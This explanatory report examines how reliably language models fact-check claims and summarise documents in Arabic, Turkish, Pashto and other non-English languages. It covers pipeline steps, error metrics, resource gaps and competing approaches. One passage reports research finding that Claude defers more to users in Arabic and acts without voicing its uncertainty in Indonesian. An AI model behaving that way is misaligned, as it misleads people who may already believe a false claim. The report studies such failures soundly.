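# Reliability of automated fact-checking and summarisation in languages other than English

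## How automated fact-checking and summarisation work, and how their errors are counted

Automated fact-checking uses software to help decide whether a public claim is true, and automatic summarisation uses software to condense a document. Newsrooms and fact-checking organisations use large language models for both. These programs learn patterns from enormous collections of text and then write new text piece by piece. A single model can read a claim in Arabic, go through evidence in English and write its conclusion in Turkish. It is harder to judge whether that conclusion is trustworthy, because researchers have run most of their tests in English. In *A multilingual hallucination benchmark*, Thoresen and Smart (2026) point out this gap for tests of invented content.

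### One claim, step by step

Suppose a post in Turkish spreads on a messaging app in August: "The reservoir is down to 4% and the council is hiding it. Share before they delete this!" A fact-checker checking it goes through roughly five steps, and software can help with each. *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2024) reviews 199 research papers on such software and describes it as support for human decisions, not as a way to determine the truth on its own.

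Fact-checking begins with claim detection, which means finding statements that evidence could settle. The 4% figure is one. The appeal to share is not a claim, and "hiding it" alleges an intention that documents may never prove. Some programs only mark sentences as worth checking or not. A language model can also rewrite a messy post as a clean statement, such as "The reservoir that supplies the city held 4% of its capacity on 3 August." This is convenient, but the post gave no date, so the model added one, and if that date is wrong, every later step checks a claim that nobody made. Vykopal and colleagues list such invented details among the known weaknesses of the step.

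The next step is fact-check matching, the search for an existing fact-check of the same claim. False claims reappear, often in another language or on another platform. *Claim Detection for Automated Fact-checking* (2024) notes that a match spares the fact-checker a second investigation. However, it can be hard to tell whether two claims are the same. An Arabic fact-check from last summer about a reservoir at 4% may look like a perfect match but concern a different city, in which case its verdict does not apply to the new claim. *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021), the older standard description of the field, has no separate matching step and goes straight from the claim to the evidence.

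Evidence retrieval is the search for documents that bear on the claim. *Pipeline and Dataset Generation for Automated Fact-checking in Almost Any Language* (2023) counts a document on the same topic as evidence only if it helps to support or refute the claim. By this standard, the water utility's daily bulletin would count but a history of the dam would not, although an ordinary search engine might rank it highly. Each of the eleven datasets for testing evidence retrieval in the survey by Vykopal and colleagues covers a single language, while the largest matching dataset they list covers 39.

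The next step is the verdict. If the bulletin for 3 August gives 31%, the verdict is "refuted". If the utility published nothing that day, it should be "not enough evidence". Some datasets allow only true and false, while others have six or more grades. Deciding on a verdict is generally called claim verification. The term covers both tests in which the model sees the evidence and tests in which it has only what it retained from training, and a good score in one is weak evidence of a good score in the other. *Show Me the Work* (2025), a study of what fact-checkers need from these tools, notes that much research whose stated aim is to automate fact-checking covers only the verdict step, without any retrieval. The developers of the many-language pipeline, however, dropped the overall verdict after feedback from users. Their program rates each document separately and leaves the conclusion to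 a person.

The last step is to write a justification, such as "The utility's bulletin for 3 August puts the reservoir at 31%, not 4%." *Automated Justification Production for Claim Veracity in Fact Checking* (2024) distinguishes four ways to do this. A program can produce the verdict and justification independently, so the two may disagree. It can decide the verdict first and pass it to the component that writes the justification, which keeps them consistent. A single model can produce both together. Or the program can break the claim into parts, reason through them in writing and reach the verdict at the end. The order matters because a justification written to fit a verdict will read just as smoothly when the verdict is wrong. More recent work, such as *DS@GT ARC at CheckThat! 2026* (2026), expands the justification from a few sentences to a full article like those that fact-checkers publish.

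Errors in early steps carry forward into later ones. If each of four steps succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed only about 66% of the time. A score for the verdict step alone, measured on clean claims with the right evidence already attached, therefore overstates the reliability of the whole system.

### A summary, and two ways for it to be wrong

The same model might be asked to summarise the utility's 900-word bulletin in one sentence. Extractive programs copy whole sentences from the document, but a language model normally writes new ones by selecting, compressing and rewording the content. Nothing in this procedure guarantees that the document supports every statement in the summary. To check the summary, a person or an LLM judge (a language model that scores another model's output) breaks it into single statements and looks for support for each in the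 document. In cross-lingual summarisation, where the summary and the document are in different languages, the checker has to be able to read both.

Suppose a bulletin reports that a reservoir is at 31%, down from 45% a year earlier, and that the water utility plans no cuts before October. A model produces this summary: "The reservoir has fallen to 31%, from 45% a year ago, after the driest July in ten years." If the national weather service's records confirm the claim about July, it passes on factuality, which is whether a statement is true of the world. It still fails on faithfulness, which is whether the source document supports the statement, because the bulletin doesn't mention July's weather.

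A summary can also be faithful to its source but false. This would happen if the utility had misprinted 13% as 31% and the summary repeated the misprint.

"Hallucination" covers failures of both kinds, so the word needs a qualifier. Thoresen and Smart, following an earlier survey, use "faithfulness hallucination" for fluent text that departs from the input or contradicts itself, and "factuality hallucination" for text that is wrong about the world, such as a claim that the Eiffel Tower is in London. The remark about July is true, but a newsroom should not excuse it, because a reader of the summary will believe that the utility blamed the weather and may quote it as having done so. Summaries can also keep to the source's subject matter but state a claim more or less firmly than the source does, as when "plans no cuts" becomes "there will be no cuts". This is one form of meaning drift. The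 justification in a fact-check is itself a small summary of the evidence, so it can contain any of these errors too.

The error rate for a set of summaries depends on whether errors are counted per statement or per summary. If ten summaries contain five statements each, and five of the fifty statements are unsupported, the error rate per statement is 10%. The share of summaries with at least one error is also 10% if all five unsupported statements are in one summary, but 50% if they are in five different summaries. An editor who has to decide whether each summary can be published without review needs the rate per summary.

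### What "lower-resource" means

A lower-resource language has much less text and labelled data than English for training and testing models. Labelled data means examples that come with the right answer, such as claims with verdicts. The size of the gap varies enormously between languages. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) counts the web text that its compilers could collect for 193 language varieties, after cleaning it and removing duplicates. Pashto, a language of Afghanistan and Pakistan, and Amharic, a language of Ethiopia, have far less text than Arabic and Turkish.

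| Language | Words of web text (billions) | Documents (millions) | English has how many times more words |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2,862 | 4,389 | – |
| Turkish | 51.7 | 117 | 55 |
| Arabic | 48.1 | 83 | 59 |
| Southern Pashto | 0.28 | 0.47 | about 10,000 |
| Amharic | 0.20 | 0.30 | about 15,000 |

Turkish has about 185 times as much text as Southern Pashto, a larger ratio than that of English to Turkish. The collection also includes sentences paired with their English translations, with 21.6 million pairs for Turkish and 17.5 million for Arabic, but it lists none for Pashto or Amharic.

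A language's resource level depends on labelled data as well as the amount of text. In *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion*, Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) sorted languages into six classes, from 0 to 5, by the number of labelled datasets in two large catalogues and the number of Wikipedia pages, a stand-in for unlabelled text. Class 0 holds 2,191 languages, 88% of those classified. Class 5 holds seven, including English. Amharic is in class 2. *OpenBibleTTS* (2026), a collection of speech recordings, uses the same scale and puts Turkish in class 4 and Egyptian Arabic, graded separately, in class 3. Other projects reduce the classes to labels such as "low" and "high". *Aya Dataset* (2024) labels classes 0 to 2 low, 3 mid, and 4 and 5 high, which makes Turkish high and Pashto low. Its companion, *Aya Model* (2024), lists Arabic as high. *From LLM to NMT* (2024), a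 study of machine translation, grades all four languages in one table: Standard Arabic and Turkish are high, Amharic is low, and Southern Pashto is very low.

Not everyone uses the labels this way. *Building Better* (2024), a survey of researchers who work with scarce data, counts Turkish and several Arabic dialects as mid- to low-resource languages and Standard Arabic as high-resource. *Endangered Languages are not Low-Resourced!* (2021) found the term "low-resourced" applied to Arabic, Chinese and Japanese in published papers, and argues that without a threshold it can mean whatever an author wants. *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) traces part of the confusion to four different things authors mean by the term: a community's political and financial circumstances, the people and digital means available, the data and tools that exist, and the community's say in what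 gets built. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) adds that being low-resourced is a state a language can leave, not a property of the language itself. These differences are a reason to ask for the underlying count whenever an argument seems to depend on a label.

Even when the raw count looks healthy, a language can also be held back by a lack of research attention or by poor-quality text. Safaya, Kurtuluş and colleagues (2022), in *MUKAYESE*, argue that Turkish has too many resources to be called "under-resourced" but still lacks organised tests because few groups work on it. *HPLT 3.0* (2025), a later release of the web collection, warns that religious content is often over-represented in its African-language data. A model that learned Amharic largely from scripture, for example, would have seen little of the language used in budget disputes.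 *HPLT 3.0* also warns that identifying a page's language and removing its menus and advertisements are harder for lower-resource languages.

### Suffixes, roots, dialects and tokens

Turkish builds words by adding suffixes to a stem. *Baraj* is "reservoir", and *barajlarımızdan* is "from our reservoirs". Safaya and colleagues note that a noun can take more than 100 forms this way, and a verb even more. A search that compares whole words will miss most of them. A one-syllable suffix can also negate a claim or mark it as inference or hearsay, distinctions that decide a verdict. *Boşaldı* means "it emptied", *boşalmadı* means "it did not empty", and *boşalmış* means "it has emptied, apparently" or "it has emptied, so people say".

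Arabic forms much of its vocabulary by fitting a root, usually three consonants, into patterns of vowels and extra letters. The root k-t-b gives *kataba* ("he wrote"), *kitāb* ("book") and *maktab* ("office"). Everyday writing leaves out the short vowels, so a single written form can stand for several words. The letters q-t-l, for example, can be read as *qatala* ("he killed") or *qutila* ("he was killed"). Readers use context to tell which is meant, but a headline or a short post may not supply it. Word order also helps less than it would in English. *AraLingBench* (Zbib, Hammoud and colleagues, 2025) describes Arabic's syntax as flexible, allowing several valid orders for the same sentence, and its inflection and derivation as rich.

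Modern Standard Arabic is the language of news, official documents and most published fact-checks, but people post in dialect. *Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models* (Alzubaidi, Alsuwaidi and colleagues, 2025) counts more than 20 dialects, which work almost as separate languages, and describes Arabic web text as scarce and lacking in variety for a language with nearly 500 million speakers. Even negation differs, so "he did not write" is *lam yaktub* in the standard language and *ma katabsh* in Egyptian. A rumour in Egyptian Arabic and the fact-check that answers it may therefore share few words, and a system that does well on standard text may still fail on the dialect posts it was bought to handle.

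Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or single characters. The tokeniser learns where to split from a body of text. If that text is mostly English, the tokeniser tends to keep common English words whole and split unfamiliar words into small pieces, so the same content takes more tokens in a lower-resource language than in English.

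How a tokeniser splits words affects error counts, because some tests report the share of *tokens* that the source does not support. Thoresen and Smart warn that heavy splitting can inflate that share. Consider a ten-word summary with one wrong word, a place name. If each word is one token, the error rate is 1 in 10, or 10%. If the tokeniser cuts the name into four pieces and leaves the other nine words whole, the rate becomes 4 in 13, or 31%, for the same mistake. If every word split into the same number of pieces, the rate would not change, so the inflation comes from uneven splitting, which is likely to affect names. Counting the share of answers with at least one bad token avoids this problem, but it makes longer answers more likely to be wrongly flagged. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of good tokens, at random, will flag about 18% of faultless 20-token answers and 33% of faultless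 40-token ones. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025) note in *Hallucination to Truth* that scores per token also depend on the tokeniser, which makes it difficult to compare models directly.

### Scoring verdicts

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that are correct. It is misleading when most claims have the same label, as they do in fact-checkers' archives. Fact-checkers have little time, so they choose claims that look doubtful and could do harm, and they seldom publish an article about a claim that turns out to be plainly true. Test sets drawn from these archives have the same imbalance. If 90 of 100 claims are false, a program that labels every claim false without reading it has an accuracy of 90%.

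Macro-F1 gives equal weight to each label, however rare. For each label, precision is the share of claims given that label that are labelled correctly, and recall is the share of claims that should have the label that receive it. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and macro-F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for all labels. Suppose a program labels 100 claims "false" when 90 are false and 10 are true. For "false", its precision is 0.90 and its recall is 1, so F1 is 0.95. It finds none of the true claims, so F1 for "true" is 0 and macro-F1 is about 0.47. A program that recognises 6 of the 10 true claims and wrongly labels 9 of the 90 false ones as true has a macro-F1 of about 0.70.

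| Program | Accuracy | F1 for "false" | F1 for "true" | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "false" | 90% | 0.95 | 0 | 0.47 |
| Finds 6 of 10 true claims, mislabels 9 of 90 false ones | 87% | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 |

The second program has lower accuracy than the first but a much higher macro-F1. A newsroom would also prefer it, particularly if its incoming claims are more evenly split between true and false than those in the archive. On a set of 50 true and 50 false claims, if each program kept its success rate on each label, the first program's accuracy would fall to 50% and the second's to 75%. The meaning of a macro-F1 score also depends on the number of labels. Guessing at random among equally common labels gives about 0.50 with two labels and 0.33 with three, so scores from a true/false test are not directly comparable with scores from a test that adds a "not enough evidence"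 label.

Both scores assume that the model always answers. Many models give no verdict when their confidence is low, and evaluating them takes two numbers. Selective accuracy is the share of the model's verdicts that are correct. Certainty rate is the share of all claims that receive a verdict. A model that gives verdicts on 40 of 100 claims and gets 36 right has a selective accuracy of 90% and a certainty rate of 40%. A model that gives verdicts on all 100 and gets 70 right has a selective accuracy of 70% and a certainty rate of 100%. The first model makes 4 mistakes and leaves 60 claims for a person to check, while the second makes 30 mistakes and leaves none. Which is more useful depends on how many people are available to check claims and how much harm a published mistake would do.

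Definitions of commitment vary. *Global-Liar* (2024) puts each statement to a model five times and counts a commitment only if at least three answers agree on "true" or on "false". A model that falls short of this counts as uncertain, even if each answer sounds confident. Some publications report selective accuracy but call it accuracy. *Facts are Harder Than Opinions* (2025) sorts answers into True, False and No verdict. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the reported accuracy and the share of claims without a verdict add up to more than 100%, which is possible only if the accuracy excludes the claims without a verdict.

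*Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback* (2024) uses another score, abstain accuracy, to measure whether a model declined to answer the right claims. The score counts both correct answers and abstentions where the answer would have been wrong. If the cautious model would have erred on 45 of the 60 claims it left unanswered, those 45 are added to its 36 correct answers, for a score of 81 out of 100. To calculate this, a tester has to make the model answer those 60 claims as well.

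## Four views on making these tools reliable outside English

A newsroom that works in Arabic, Turkish or Pashto can try to make these tools reliable in four ways. It can buy the strongest general model, route the work through English, use a model built for its language or for fact-checking, or have speakers of the language test the tool and review what it writes. Several organisations that argue for one of these approaches also supply it. Anthropic sells general models, Factiverse sells a fact-checking service, and Respond Crisis Translation provides human translators. That is a reason to look closely at what each of them measured, though it doesn't make them wrong.

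### Stronger general models

General models such as GPT, Claude and Gemini handle many tasks in many languages. People who favour them see poor performance in Amharic or Yoruba mainly as a weakness of early models that each generation reduces without newsrooms having to collect data. OpenAI made a modest version of this claim in 2024, when it wrote that GPT-4o narrowed the gap between English and languages with little presence online. It had worked with outside researchers on tests in Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba. Anthropic began to report the gap in 2026, with Claude Sonnet 4.6.

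The latest figures are impressive. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives an average accuracy of 94.0% on Global-MMLU, which extends a broad English knowledge exam to 42 languages. The same model scored 93.0% on MILU, a test of culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English. Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, a page for software developers, compares the company's models as of December 2026 with their own performance in English. These are some of its figures, each a percentage of the same model's English score on Global-MMLU:

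| Model | Arabic | Hindi | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 | 99.6 | 99.4 | 99.2 | 98.5 |
| Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 98.3 | 96.3 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 98.3 | 98.5 | 96.9 | 93.6 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 96.6 | 96.6 | 94.0 | 87.0 |

For Fable 5.2 the gap has nearly gone, even in Yoruba. For Haiku 5.5, the cheapest of the four, the gap is wider than 87.0% of the English score may suggest. If a model answers 90% of the English questions correctly, 87.0% of that score would be 78%, so wrong answers would rise from 10 in 100 to 22. At Fable's 98.5%, they would rise only to 11.

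However, Global-MMLU tests knowledge, not whether a model can weigh a claim against a water utility's bulletin or summarise the bulletin without adding anything. Anthropic's table also has no row for Turkish. Anthropic writes in the system card that output quality varies by language, and it advises developers to test the languages they need. A stronger model may also answer more often. On factual questions without access to sources, Claude Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, abstained less than Mythos 5 and gave both more correct and more incorrect answers. The belief that the gap will close for fact-checking too is therefore an extrapolation from knowledge tests, though a reasonable one given how small the gap on those tests has become.

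### Working through English

A newsroom can also run most of the process in English, where the tools work better. A program translates a Turkish claim into English, a model searches for evidence and reaches a verdict in English, and the program translates the verdict back into Turkish.

Translating into English first may improve verdicts, partly because models seem to reason better in English. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* (2025) compared models' reasoning across languages and found an English advantage in both the final answers and the written reasoning. Models may also be working through English already. *Choosing the Right Language Mode at Inference Time for Multilingual Reliability* (2026) cites evidence that their internal processing often has an English-centred structure whatever the language of the question, and that their written reasoning tends to drift into English. If so, a separate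 translation step replaces a hidden conversion with one that a person can read and correct. In fact-checking, Rahman and colleagues report that models often judged claims more accurately from English translations than from the originals, even when the claims involved non-English sources.

A newsroom doesn't have to translate the whole prompt into English. *How and Where to Translate?* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which translating only the context into English worked better than leaving the whole prompt in the original language. This held for summarisation and for deciding whether one text follows from another, which is close to the verdict step in fact-checking. In another experiment, translating only the worked examples in the prompt gave the best results for lower-resource languages and made little difference for high-resource ones. The best choice depends on the task, the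 language, the quality of the translation, the tokeniser and the model, so a newsroom can't assume that a setting that worked elsewhere will work for it.

Translation can also add to scarce labelled data. For a 2025 competition on checking numerical claims, a team at the company TIFIN that included Suresh translated Arabic and Spanish examples into English because the English training set had too few examples of some verdicts.

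Translating into English first can introduce mistakes before any other step. *The Reasoning Lingua Franca* warns that translating questions into English sometimes causes errors that a model would probably avoid by reasoning in the original language. A program that translates the Turkish *boşalmış* as "it has emptied" presents hearsay as fact before the search for evidence begins.

### Native data and purpose-built models

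Some developers build on real fact-checks or on native data, which is text first written in the language concerned rather than translated into it. They argue that broad ability is no substitute for training on the specific task. Factiverse, a Norwegian company, trains small models to check facts in many languages, while the Saudi Data and AI Authority built ALLaM, a family of general models, for Arabic and English.

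In an interview with the telecoms company Orange, Factiverse described its models as "specifically designed to optimise fact-checking performance". It fine-tunes existing models, which means training them further on examples of one task. The model it uses to check claims has 278 million parameters (the adjustable numbers set during training), which is very small by current standards. It compares a claim with one passage of evidence at a time and labels the result "supports", "refutes" or "mixed". The system then combines the labels from all the passages.

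In *Multilingual Fact-Checking at Scale*, Amatya and Setty (2026) give three reasons why they think a small model trained for the task can compete with far larger ones. First, there are only three possible answers, so training a small model to choose between them takes fewer examples than getting a general model to follow an instruction reliably. Second, the small model was initially trained on many languages, whereas developers of large models increasingly neglect lower-resource languages when training them to follow instructions. Third, large models learn to write fluent justifications, but their verdict on the same claim can change from one run to the next.

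Factiverse still uses general models to rewrite claims so that they make sense on their own, to turn them into search questions and to write the justification. It has become more modest about how well its small models perform. Setty (2024), in *Surprising Efficacy of Fine-Tuned Transformers for Fact-Checking over Larger Language Models*, reported that they beat GPT-4. Two years later Amatya and Setty found GPT-5.2 slightly ahead on verdicts, by a margin that could be chance. They now put more emphasis on speed, cost and privacy, since a newsroom can run the small models on its own machines without sending sensitive material to another company.

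Independent evidence supports the same conclusion, at least for older models. *When Scale Meets Diversity* (Shcharbakova, 2025) compared models on claims in 25 languages with seven possible verdicts. XLM-R, a model with 270 million parameters, reached a macro-F1 of 57.7%. Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral Nemo, in versions with 7 to 12 billion parameters, reached at most 16.9%. Guessing at random among seven equally common labels would give about 14%, so even the best of these three did little better than chance. All three date from 2024 and were small even then, so the result is a poor guide to the models in Anthropic's table.

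Bari, Alnumay and colleagues (2024), in *ALLaM*, write that leading models learn mainly from English and often lack a connection to regional cultures, which could slowly make cultures more alike. They add that Llama 2, the Meta model they started from, often split Arabic words into single characters. This made Arabic slower to train on and generate, and meant that less Arabic text fitted into the model's input. To build ALLaM, they trained an Arabic tokeniser, added its tokens to Llama 2's vocabulary and continued training the model on a mixture of Arabic and English.

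Even the ALLaM project ran short of native Arabic data. Half of the 540 billion Arabic tokens that Bari and colleagues assembled were machine-translated from English. Training took about 5 million processor hours, or about 200 days of non-stop work on 1,024 processors, the most the team had. *Large Language Models and Arabic Content* (2025), a review, warns that such costs may shut out academics and that ALLaM still has difficulty with dialects. A single newsroom could afford to fine-tune a small model, but not to build a model like ALLaM.

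### Review by people who speak the language

Roya Pakzad founded Taraaz, a non-profit that studies how technology affects human rights. According to *Roya Pakzad*, the Mozilla Foundation's profile of her as one of its fellows, humanitarian organisations increasingly use chatbots to deliver life-saving information, and evaluating these tools properly requires methods centred on the communities they serve. In 2025, Taraaz and linguists from Respond Crisis Translation, which helps asylum seekers, assessed answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Mistral Small in Arabic, Farsi, Pashto and Kurdish Sorani. Respond Crisis Translation's *Lost in AI mistranslation* reports that they found every model's answers worse in these languages than in English.

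They argue that some of the worst errors are not errors of language. This argument doesn't depend on those three models, which newer ones have replaced. In one test about a political refugee, the Farsi answer advised contacting the Iranian embassy. That advice could be grammatically perfect, and in English translation it would look like ordinary consular information. Only someone who knows why the person fled would see the danger. Newsrooms face milder versions, such as a summary that repeats a ministry's euphemism as if it were a neutral description.

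Respond Crisis Translation wants native speakers who know the context to evaluate a tool in each language before anyone uses it, and skilled linguists to review its translations afterwards. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026), a newsletter about localisation, describes research published by Anthropic in July that gives this some support. In Arabic, Claude defers more to the user and keeps its answers short, and in Indonesian it carries out requests without mentioning its uncertainty. An accuracy table wouldn't reveal either habit, and both matter in fact-checking because the person asking may already believe the false claim.

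### Combining the views on a small budget

These approaches are easy to combine in principle. ALLaM, a purpose-built model, was trained partly on translations, and Factiverse used translated examples to train the model that ranks its evidence. Amatya and Setty suggest a hybrid in which the small model keeps its high-confidence verdicts and passes the remaining claims to a large one. Almost everyone also accepts some human checking. Factiverse presents its verdicts as support for fact-checkers and journalists, and Anthropic's advice to test each language is a milder version of what Taraaz asks for.

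The four views conflict when money is short. Suppose a newsroom compares 10,000 claims a month with 20 passages each, for a total of 200,000 decisions. At the rates that Amatya and Setty estimated in June 2026, the small model would cost less than $2 a month, GPT-5.2 $140 and Claude Opus 4.6 $1,080. But the small model's figure covers only computing. Factiverse trained its verdict model on 46,619 examples from published fact-checks and from experts who used its product. A newsroom without such examples would need about 2,300 hours from people who read the language well to label as many, at three minutes each.

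The people who label the training data are the same people who would review the tool's output. A newsroom may have only two staff who read Pashto, and while they are labelling data they aren't checking output. They also can't test the model on the training examples, because it may do well on examples it has already seen and still fail on new ones.

*Scaling Truth* (Qazi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models, from Llama 2 to GPT-4o and o1-preview, and found that the smaller ones gave definite verdicts more often and got more of them wrong. These models are out of date, but Haiku 5.5's result in Yoruba suggests that the performance of cheaper models still drops the most outside English. A newsroom that buys a cheap model therefore needs more review, but buying the best model leaves less money for reviewers. Translation is the cheapest way to start, since an editor who reads only English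 can run the whole process, but that editor can't tell when the translation is wrong. Having a speaker of the language check a small sample is probably the last thing to cut, because without that check the newsroom can't know whether anything else it paid for is working.

### Where the views disagree

Four questions divide these views, and the answers would change what a newsroom should buy.

1. How large is the gap now? Anthropic's scores suggest that it is very small for the best models, at least in tests of knowledge. *Large Language Models for Multilingual Previously Fact-Checked Claim Detection*, a test of seven models in 20 languages, found that they matched claims to existing fact-checks well in high-resource languages but struggled in lower-resource ones. Qazi and colleagues found the widest gaps for non-English languages and for claims from the Global South, but with models that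 are now old. If current models judge claims in Amharic as well as they answer exam questions, the case for translation and special training shrinks to cost and privacy.

2. Does translation lose what matters? *When Language Shapes Thought* (2025) found that the GPT and Gemini models it tested answered better in the original language than from an English translation, in every language in the study. Its explanation for the opposite results in earlier research is that English sources document general knowledge more fully. *CulturALL* (2026), a test built around everyday situations in different cultures, also found lower accuracy with English translations than with the original wording. On this account, translation might help with a claim about vaccines and do harm with one about a town council.

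3. Does local training teach a model to verify claims, or only to recognise patterns in the data? Because most claims in fact-checkers' archives are false, a model could learn which topics and phrases usually go with "false" without comparing anything with the evidence. Factiverse removes phrases such as "we rate this false" from its training evidence for this reason. A stricter test would keep the claim, replace the evidence with a document that supports the opposite conclusion, and see whether the verdict changes.

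4. Can automatic scores settle any of this? In the Taraaz study, an LLM judge was never "unsure" in 655 evaluations and found fewer problems than the linguists did. Translation can distort a test as well. Qazi and colleagues put all non-English answers through Google Translate before people labelled them, so a translation error could pass for a model's error or hide one. Amatya and Setty translated English sentences into 114 languages to test how well models pick out claims worth checking, and they acknowledge that such sentences may not be as hard as native ones. If speakers of a language haven't checked the scores, a newsroom can't rely on them to answer the other three questions.

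## How much less accurate verdicts are outside English, and whether the gap is closing

The four views differ first on how far verdicts in other languages fall behind verdicts in English. The largest comparisons seem to disagree. In one, accuracy drops by no more than 4.3% from English to Portuguese or Hindi. In another, GPT-3.5 gets 46% of its Arabic verdicts wrong, against 17.1% of its German ones. Some of the disagreement comes from how researchers treat claims that a model leaves unanswered, and some from which claims the fact-checkers in each country chose to check. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and a newsroom is unlikely to buy any of them now, but the comparisons are still useful for working out where the gaps come from.

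### Fewer verdicts outside English

Qazi and colleagues started with 302,288 claims from 250 fact-checking organisations. They removed duplicates and every claim rated between true and false, such as "misleading". That left 137,393 claims, 91% of them false. From these they drew a test set of 5,000 claims in 47 languages, dated from 2009 to 2023, and added true claims where they could find them, so that 41% of the set was true.

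The nine models assessed these claims without being given evidence or web search. Three of the four prompts were as simple as a reader asking "Is this true?" and were in the same language as the claim. The fourth, in English, instructed the model to act as a professional fact-checker and to answer "true" or "false" only when absolutely certain. Two people labelled each answer to the three simple prompts as "true", "false" or "other", using "other" if the answer included the word "probably".

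GPT-4o's selective accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the claims where it gave a verdict, reached 89%, but with the fact-checker prompt it gave a verdict on fewer than 40% of the claims. Llama 2 7B, a small Meta model from 2023, gave a verdict on up to 88%, and about 60% of those verdicts were correct. For every 100 Portuguese claims, GPT-4 gave about 22 correct verdicts and 5 wrong ones, while Llama 2 7B gave about 52 correct and 30 wrong.

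Small models also followed instructions about caution poorly. Mistral 7B, another small model from 2023, gave a verdict on 2,269 of the 5,000 claims when asked "Is this true?" and on 4,902 when given the prompt that required absolute certainty.

To compare languages, Qazi and colleagues used the four with the most claims, which leaves out Arabic and Turkish. Selective accuracy was significantly lower in Portuguese and Hindi than in English, by up to 4.3%. The certainty rate fell much further. The counts they published for the three plain prompts work out as follows:

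| Model | English | Portuguese | Spanish | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 79% | 82% | 68% | 45% |
| Llama 2 70B | 72% | 64% | 39% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | 59% | 53% | 49% | 28% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 27% | 22% | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 41% | 32% | 30% |
| All eight models given these prompts | 67% | 58% | 46% | 30% |

The models gave a verdict on two-thirds of the English claims and fewer than a third of the Hindi ones. The 4.3% difference in accuracy is therefore hard to interpret, because selective accuracy covers only the claims that a model answered. If a model answers the easiest third of the Hindi claims and the easier two-thirds of the English ones, similar accuracy on both tells us little about how it would do on the claims it skipped. The true gap in ability is probably wider than 4.3%.

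The gap may still be narrower than the certainty rates imply. Machine translation may have added or removed hedges in the non-English answers before the annotators saw them. The test set also includes claims about pictures, such as "A photo shows Brian Kemp posing with Gregory McMichael", which no model can check from text alone. If Indian fact-checkers deal with more photographs and videos than American ones do, Hindi would have a lower certainty rate even if the model read Hindi perfectly.

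### Claims about places that models know less about

The effect of language is also hard to separate from that of geography. Qazi and colleagues had two people sort the claims by whether they concerned the Global North or the Global South, so a claim about South African infrastructure spending counted as southern even if a politician made it in English. They then compared 1,000 claims from each region, with equal numbers of true and false claims.

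GPT-4o gave a verdict on 509 of the northern claims but only 224 of the southern ones. For five of the nine models, selective accuracy (accuracy on the claims a model gave a verdict on) was between 6.2% and 12.1% lower for southern claims than for northern ones. These drops were larger than the largest drop between languages. GPT-4o's accuracy was 3.9% lower, which could be due to chance.

A model may therefore give an uncertain verdict on a claim in Hindi because it processes Hindi less well, or because it has less information about the district council in question. Translating the claim into English might help with the language problem, but it can't supply facts about the council. Providing evidence might help with the missing information, as long as the evidence exists and the model can process it. To separate the two causes properly, a tester would need the same claims in several languages,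 which fact-checkers' archives rarely contain.

### Which languages do worst

*Facts are Harder Than Opinions* covers far more claims, 61,514 in 30 languages, including 1,857 in Arabic and 1,754 in Turkish. The researchers prompted five models in English to label batches of claims as true, false or "no verdict", again from memory.

| Model | Reported accuracy | Claims without a verdict |
|---|---|---|
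| GPT-4o (May 2024 version) | 73.3% | 43.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024 version) | 69.4% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 10.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 54.6% | 25.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 53.4% | 36.7% |

These scores are less impressive than they look. The study treats 50% as chance because there are two possible verdicts, but it counts "mostly false" and "partly false or misleading" claims as false. More than half of its claims come from X-Fact, an older collection of fact-checks. In X-Fact's training set, "false" and "partly true/misleading" claims alone make up 62%. On a set of claims with that mix, a program that always answered "false" would beat both Mixtral and the larger Llama.

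GPT-3.5's error rate was highest in Serbian (49.9%), Arabic (46%) and Polish (41.9%), and lowest in German (17.1%) and Dutch (12.5%). Each of these languages has at least 800 claims, so sampling error can't explain differences this large.

Differences in the difficulty of the claims might explain some of the gaps between languages. GPT-3.5 was wrong on 41.2% of claims stated as facts but only 21.3% of those expressed as opinions. It was also wrong more often about the economy and the environment (37.1%) than about health (21.9%). If 80% of the claims in one language's archive were stated as facts, and only 20% in another's, the model would get 37% of the first archive wrong and 25% of the second at these rates, a gap of 12 points even if it handled both languages equally well. The highest error rate in the study, 67.6%, was for Serbian claims from before 2019 about the economy or the environment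 that were stated as facts. The lowest, 5.2%, was for German opinions about health from 2019 onwards. These two groups differ in topic, date and type of claim as well as language.

A regression deals with part of this problem by estimating the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. With features such as a claim's age, type and rating held constant, the odds of a correct verdict were 0.43 times the English odds in Arabic and 0.58 times in Polish. If GPT-3.5 were right on 75% of English claims, it would be right on about 56% of comparable Arabic ones. Arabic therefore seems to have been a real weakness of GPT-3.5, although the comparison depends on the model's own labels for what counts as fact or opinion, and the researchers checked only 50 of those labels by hand.

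Two studies from 2025 used only X-Fact, a dataset of 31,189 claims in 25 languages. It comes closer to a newsroom's work because most claims have several pieces of evidence attached. Models choose among seven verdicts, including "complicated". X-Fact excludes websites that fact-check in English, so researchers can use it to compare other languages with one another but not with English.

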